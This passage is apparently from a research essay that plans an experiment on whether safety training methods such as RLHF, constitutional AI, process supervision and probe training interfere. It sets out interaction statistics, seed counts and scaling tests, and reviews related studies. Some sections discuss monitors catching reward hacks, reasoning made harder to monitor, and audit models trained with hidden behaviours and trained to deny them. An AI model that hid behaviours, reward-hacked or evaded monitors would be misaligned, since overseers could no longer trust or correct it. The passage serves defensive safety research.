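The arm with B alone is easy to leave out. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models with pairs of defences for safety, privacy and fairness, in 144 ordered combinations. They found 57 conflicts, in which the later defence achieved its own goal but weakened the earlier one. They measured the damage as the share of the earlier defence's gain that the later one reversed.

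Suppose safety training cuts harmful compliance from 40% to 20%, and later training against bias raises it to 26%. By this measure, the later training has reversed 30% of the gain. But if the same bias training would have raised harmful compliance from 40% to 46% in a model with no safety training, the interaction is 26 − 20 − 46 + 40 = 0. Bias training then adds 6 percentage points with or without safety training, so the remedy would be better bias training, whatever other techniques the developer uses. Meng and colleagues could distinguish this case from a real interaction without training any more models, because each defence also comes first in some of their sequences.

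### How many runs are enough?

Suppose results from different seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each pair of techniques appears with every combination of the other two, so researchers can average over those, and each of the four averages in the interaction formula then rests on 20 runs. The standard error of a pairwise interaction is

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{2^2}{20}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

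The standard error would be 1.8 points using only the four arms that leave the other two techniques off. The average is a fair summary only if the other techniques do not change the interaction much. The arms with three and four techniques would help check this. The average has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points for one pair, or about 2.4 points if it has to hold for all six pairs at once. The test would clearly show an interaction of 10 points but not one of 2 points.

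Published figures suggest that a standard deviation of 2 points is a reasonable guess, but the true value could be higher. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports increases in stereotyped answers of 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points across three seeds of the same training, a standard deviation of about 0.4. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, estimates that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per arm, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. By the usual sample-size formula, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 5 points. Five seeds would then give a standard error of 2.2, and reducing it to 0.9 would take about 31 seeds per arm, or 500 runs for the main experiment alone. Repeating one arm a few times beforehand would show how many seeds each outcome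 needs.

Each run should repeat the whole pipeline with a new seed. If all five runs of an arm share one reward model or one training probe, their spread doesn't include the random variation from training it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* repeated the later reinforcement learning but trained each constitution into the model only once, so its comparisons between constitutions rest on a single run of that training for each one.

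Repeated runs can also reveal effects that a rougher estimate hides. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, then repeated every combination with a second seed and found that the noise was about six times smaller. Several interactions that had looked like chance turned out to be real, though small. (Sengupta's figures for interactions are half the size that the formula above would give, because they compare averages over two arms each.)

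### Can better training close the gap?

If two techniques interfere, the next step is to find out whether they are incompatible in principle or only in practice. The quantity to follow is the gap between the pair and the better single technique. Researchers would vary three things:

- model size, to see whether more capacity helps
- data, by adding examples, removing contradictory labels and giving the model more context
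- the optimiser, by trying methods designed to avoid conflict

Suppose the gap is 12 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 6 points at 8 billion and 3 points at 64 billion. The gap halves with each increase in size and seems to be approaching zero, which suggests a practical incompatibility. If the gaps are instead 12, 9 and 7.5 points, the improvement shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, and the gap will level off at about 6 if that pattern continues. With five seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, each gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so three sizes give only a rough idea of the trend.

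Even if the gap stops shrinking, the two goals could still be compatible in principle, because every method tried so far might share a weakness. More failures can't rule this out, but one model that fully meets both goals would show that they are compatible.

Researchers can learn more by looking at where the remaining failures occur. If they are spread across all kinds of prompt, better training might still remove them. If they cluster on prompts where human and AI judges prefer different responses, researchers can then supply information that the model lacked, such as whether the person asking about a lock is a locksmith. If the failures disappear, missing information caused them. If the judges still disagree when they and the model know everything relevant, the goals conflict.

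Two studies show how differently such tests can turn out. In six of their conflicts, Meng and colleagues added a penalty for moving certain internal activations against the direction in which the earlier defence had moved them. None of the six earlier defences then weakened, and the later ones kept about 97% or more of their gains. Those conflicts were practical, at least in the researchers' single runs. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of contrary data overrode the charter in models of 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, across a wide range of training budgets. More capacity could hardly have helped, since the contrary examples rewarded the opposite choice in the same kind of situation.

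### Which results would count against each side?

Researchers should settle this before they see any data, including how large a difference has to be to matter. The table uses 5 points.

| Claim | Evidence against the claim | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and constitutional AI interfere | The pair is within 5 points of the better single technique, or ahead of it, on both harmful compliance and over-refusal | The pair is more than 5 points worse on either outcome, at every strength and in both orders |
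| Process supervision spoils reasoning as a check | A fixed monitor catches the same share of hacks with and without it | The monitor catches a smaller share of hacks on the same tasks |
| Training on one probe spoils others | Held-out probes stay accurate | Held-out probes lose accuracy while the bad behaviour remains |
| An observed conflict is one of principle | The gap closes with size, data or a better optimiser | The gap levels off, and the remaining failures are on prompts with contradictory labels |

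A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two techniques are compatible. An interaction of 1 point rules out a 5-point problem if the margin of error is 1.8, but rules out very little if the margin is 6. Sengupta applied this kind of test and concluded that the gains mostly combined, because the largest interaction, even with its margin of error added, was smaller than the size chosen as important in practice.

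Results can differ between rows of the table, so people who expect incompatibility and people who expect compatibility could both be right. The first group could accept good results for RLHF with constitutional AI and still cite the probe results as evidence of incompatibility, and the second group could do the reverse.

### Published experiments that come closest

*It's Just a Small Weapon* has the most similar design. It compares models with and without constitution training, before and after a second kind of training, and with and without a continued reward for following the constitution. It also measures harmful answers, lying, capability and how often monitors catch cheating. But the second kind of training deliberately rewards bad behaviour, so the study tests whether the effects of constitution training withstand it, not whether constitution training works alongside another safety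 technique. The study doesn't include process supervision or probe training, and it uses one model size.

Meng and colleagues cover training order and different models best, and their safety training on preference pairs is a reasonable proxy for RLHF. However, they do not include the other three techniques, and they ran each combination only once. *Think-Reflect-Revise* has all four arms for one pair of training stages, but both stages teach the same behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues match compute and data carefully but vary only one factor. *Learning to Be Monitored* compares three ways of making reasoning easier to monitor, on three models, but tests each separately against the starting model, not in combination.

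These studies do not test the combinations in dispute. None of them adds a step-by-step reward on the reasoning, or a probe in the reward, to preference or constitution training and then applies held-out checks.

### Cost and small models

The proposed experiment can start all its arms from one pretrained model, so it doesn't need to repeat pretraining. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips to pretrain each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and 80 such runs would take 1.6 million hours. If each of the experiment's 240 training runs took 200 chip-hours, the total would be 48,000, less than pretraining three such models. Human labels are also expensive, but all the arms can share them.

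Repeating the full set of runs on larger models would be too expensive for most research groups. A sensible compromise is to run the full set on a small model, then repeat only the pairs of techniques that interact on larger ones. Testing two pairs takes at most seven arms, or 35 runs, at each model size.

Tests on a small model may miss a conflict that matters in a large one. Baines and colleagues left a 4-billion-parameter model out of their main comparisons because charter training had no effect on it at any dose they tried. Two techniques cannot interfere if one of them does nothing, so researchers should first check that each technique works alone at the chosen size. Small models may also have to write down reasoning that larger ones can do silently, which would make process supervision look safer than it is.

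Small models can also mislead by showing conflicts that larger models don't have. In Meng and colleagues' tests, removing private information after safety training reversed 70% of the safety gain in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but improved safety further in a 7-billion-parameter one. The two models are from different generations, so size may not explain the difference. Adversarial safety training after bias training, however, reversed between 30% and 72% of the earlier gain in all six models. A conflict found in a small model is therefore worth retesting in larger ones, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen in them.

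### Test models with planted flaws

To measure probe accuracy, researchers need models with known faults, and the surest way to get them is to train the faults in. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country or deferring to users too readily, and was trained not to admit it. An AI investigator then used various tools to try to identify the behaviour.

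The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the model had learned from example conversations, the same tools made almost no difference. A probe that finds planted flaws may therefore be picking up traces of the planting method, and a flaw that arises naturally in training might leave different traces or none.

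The proposed experiment should therefore plant each flaw in at least two ways and apply the safety techniques afterwards. Two flaws and two methods would give four flawed starting models. Running all 16 arms on each model would take 320 more runs. The question about probes needs only four arms, with probe training and process supervision each on or off, which would take 80 runs. Researchers would also have to test the model's behaviour after training, because a probe may fail to detect a flaw that remains.
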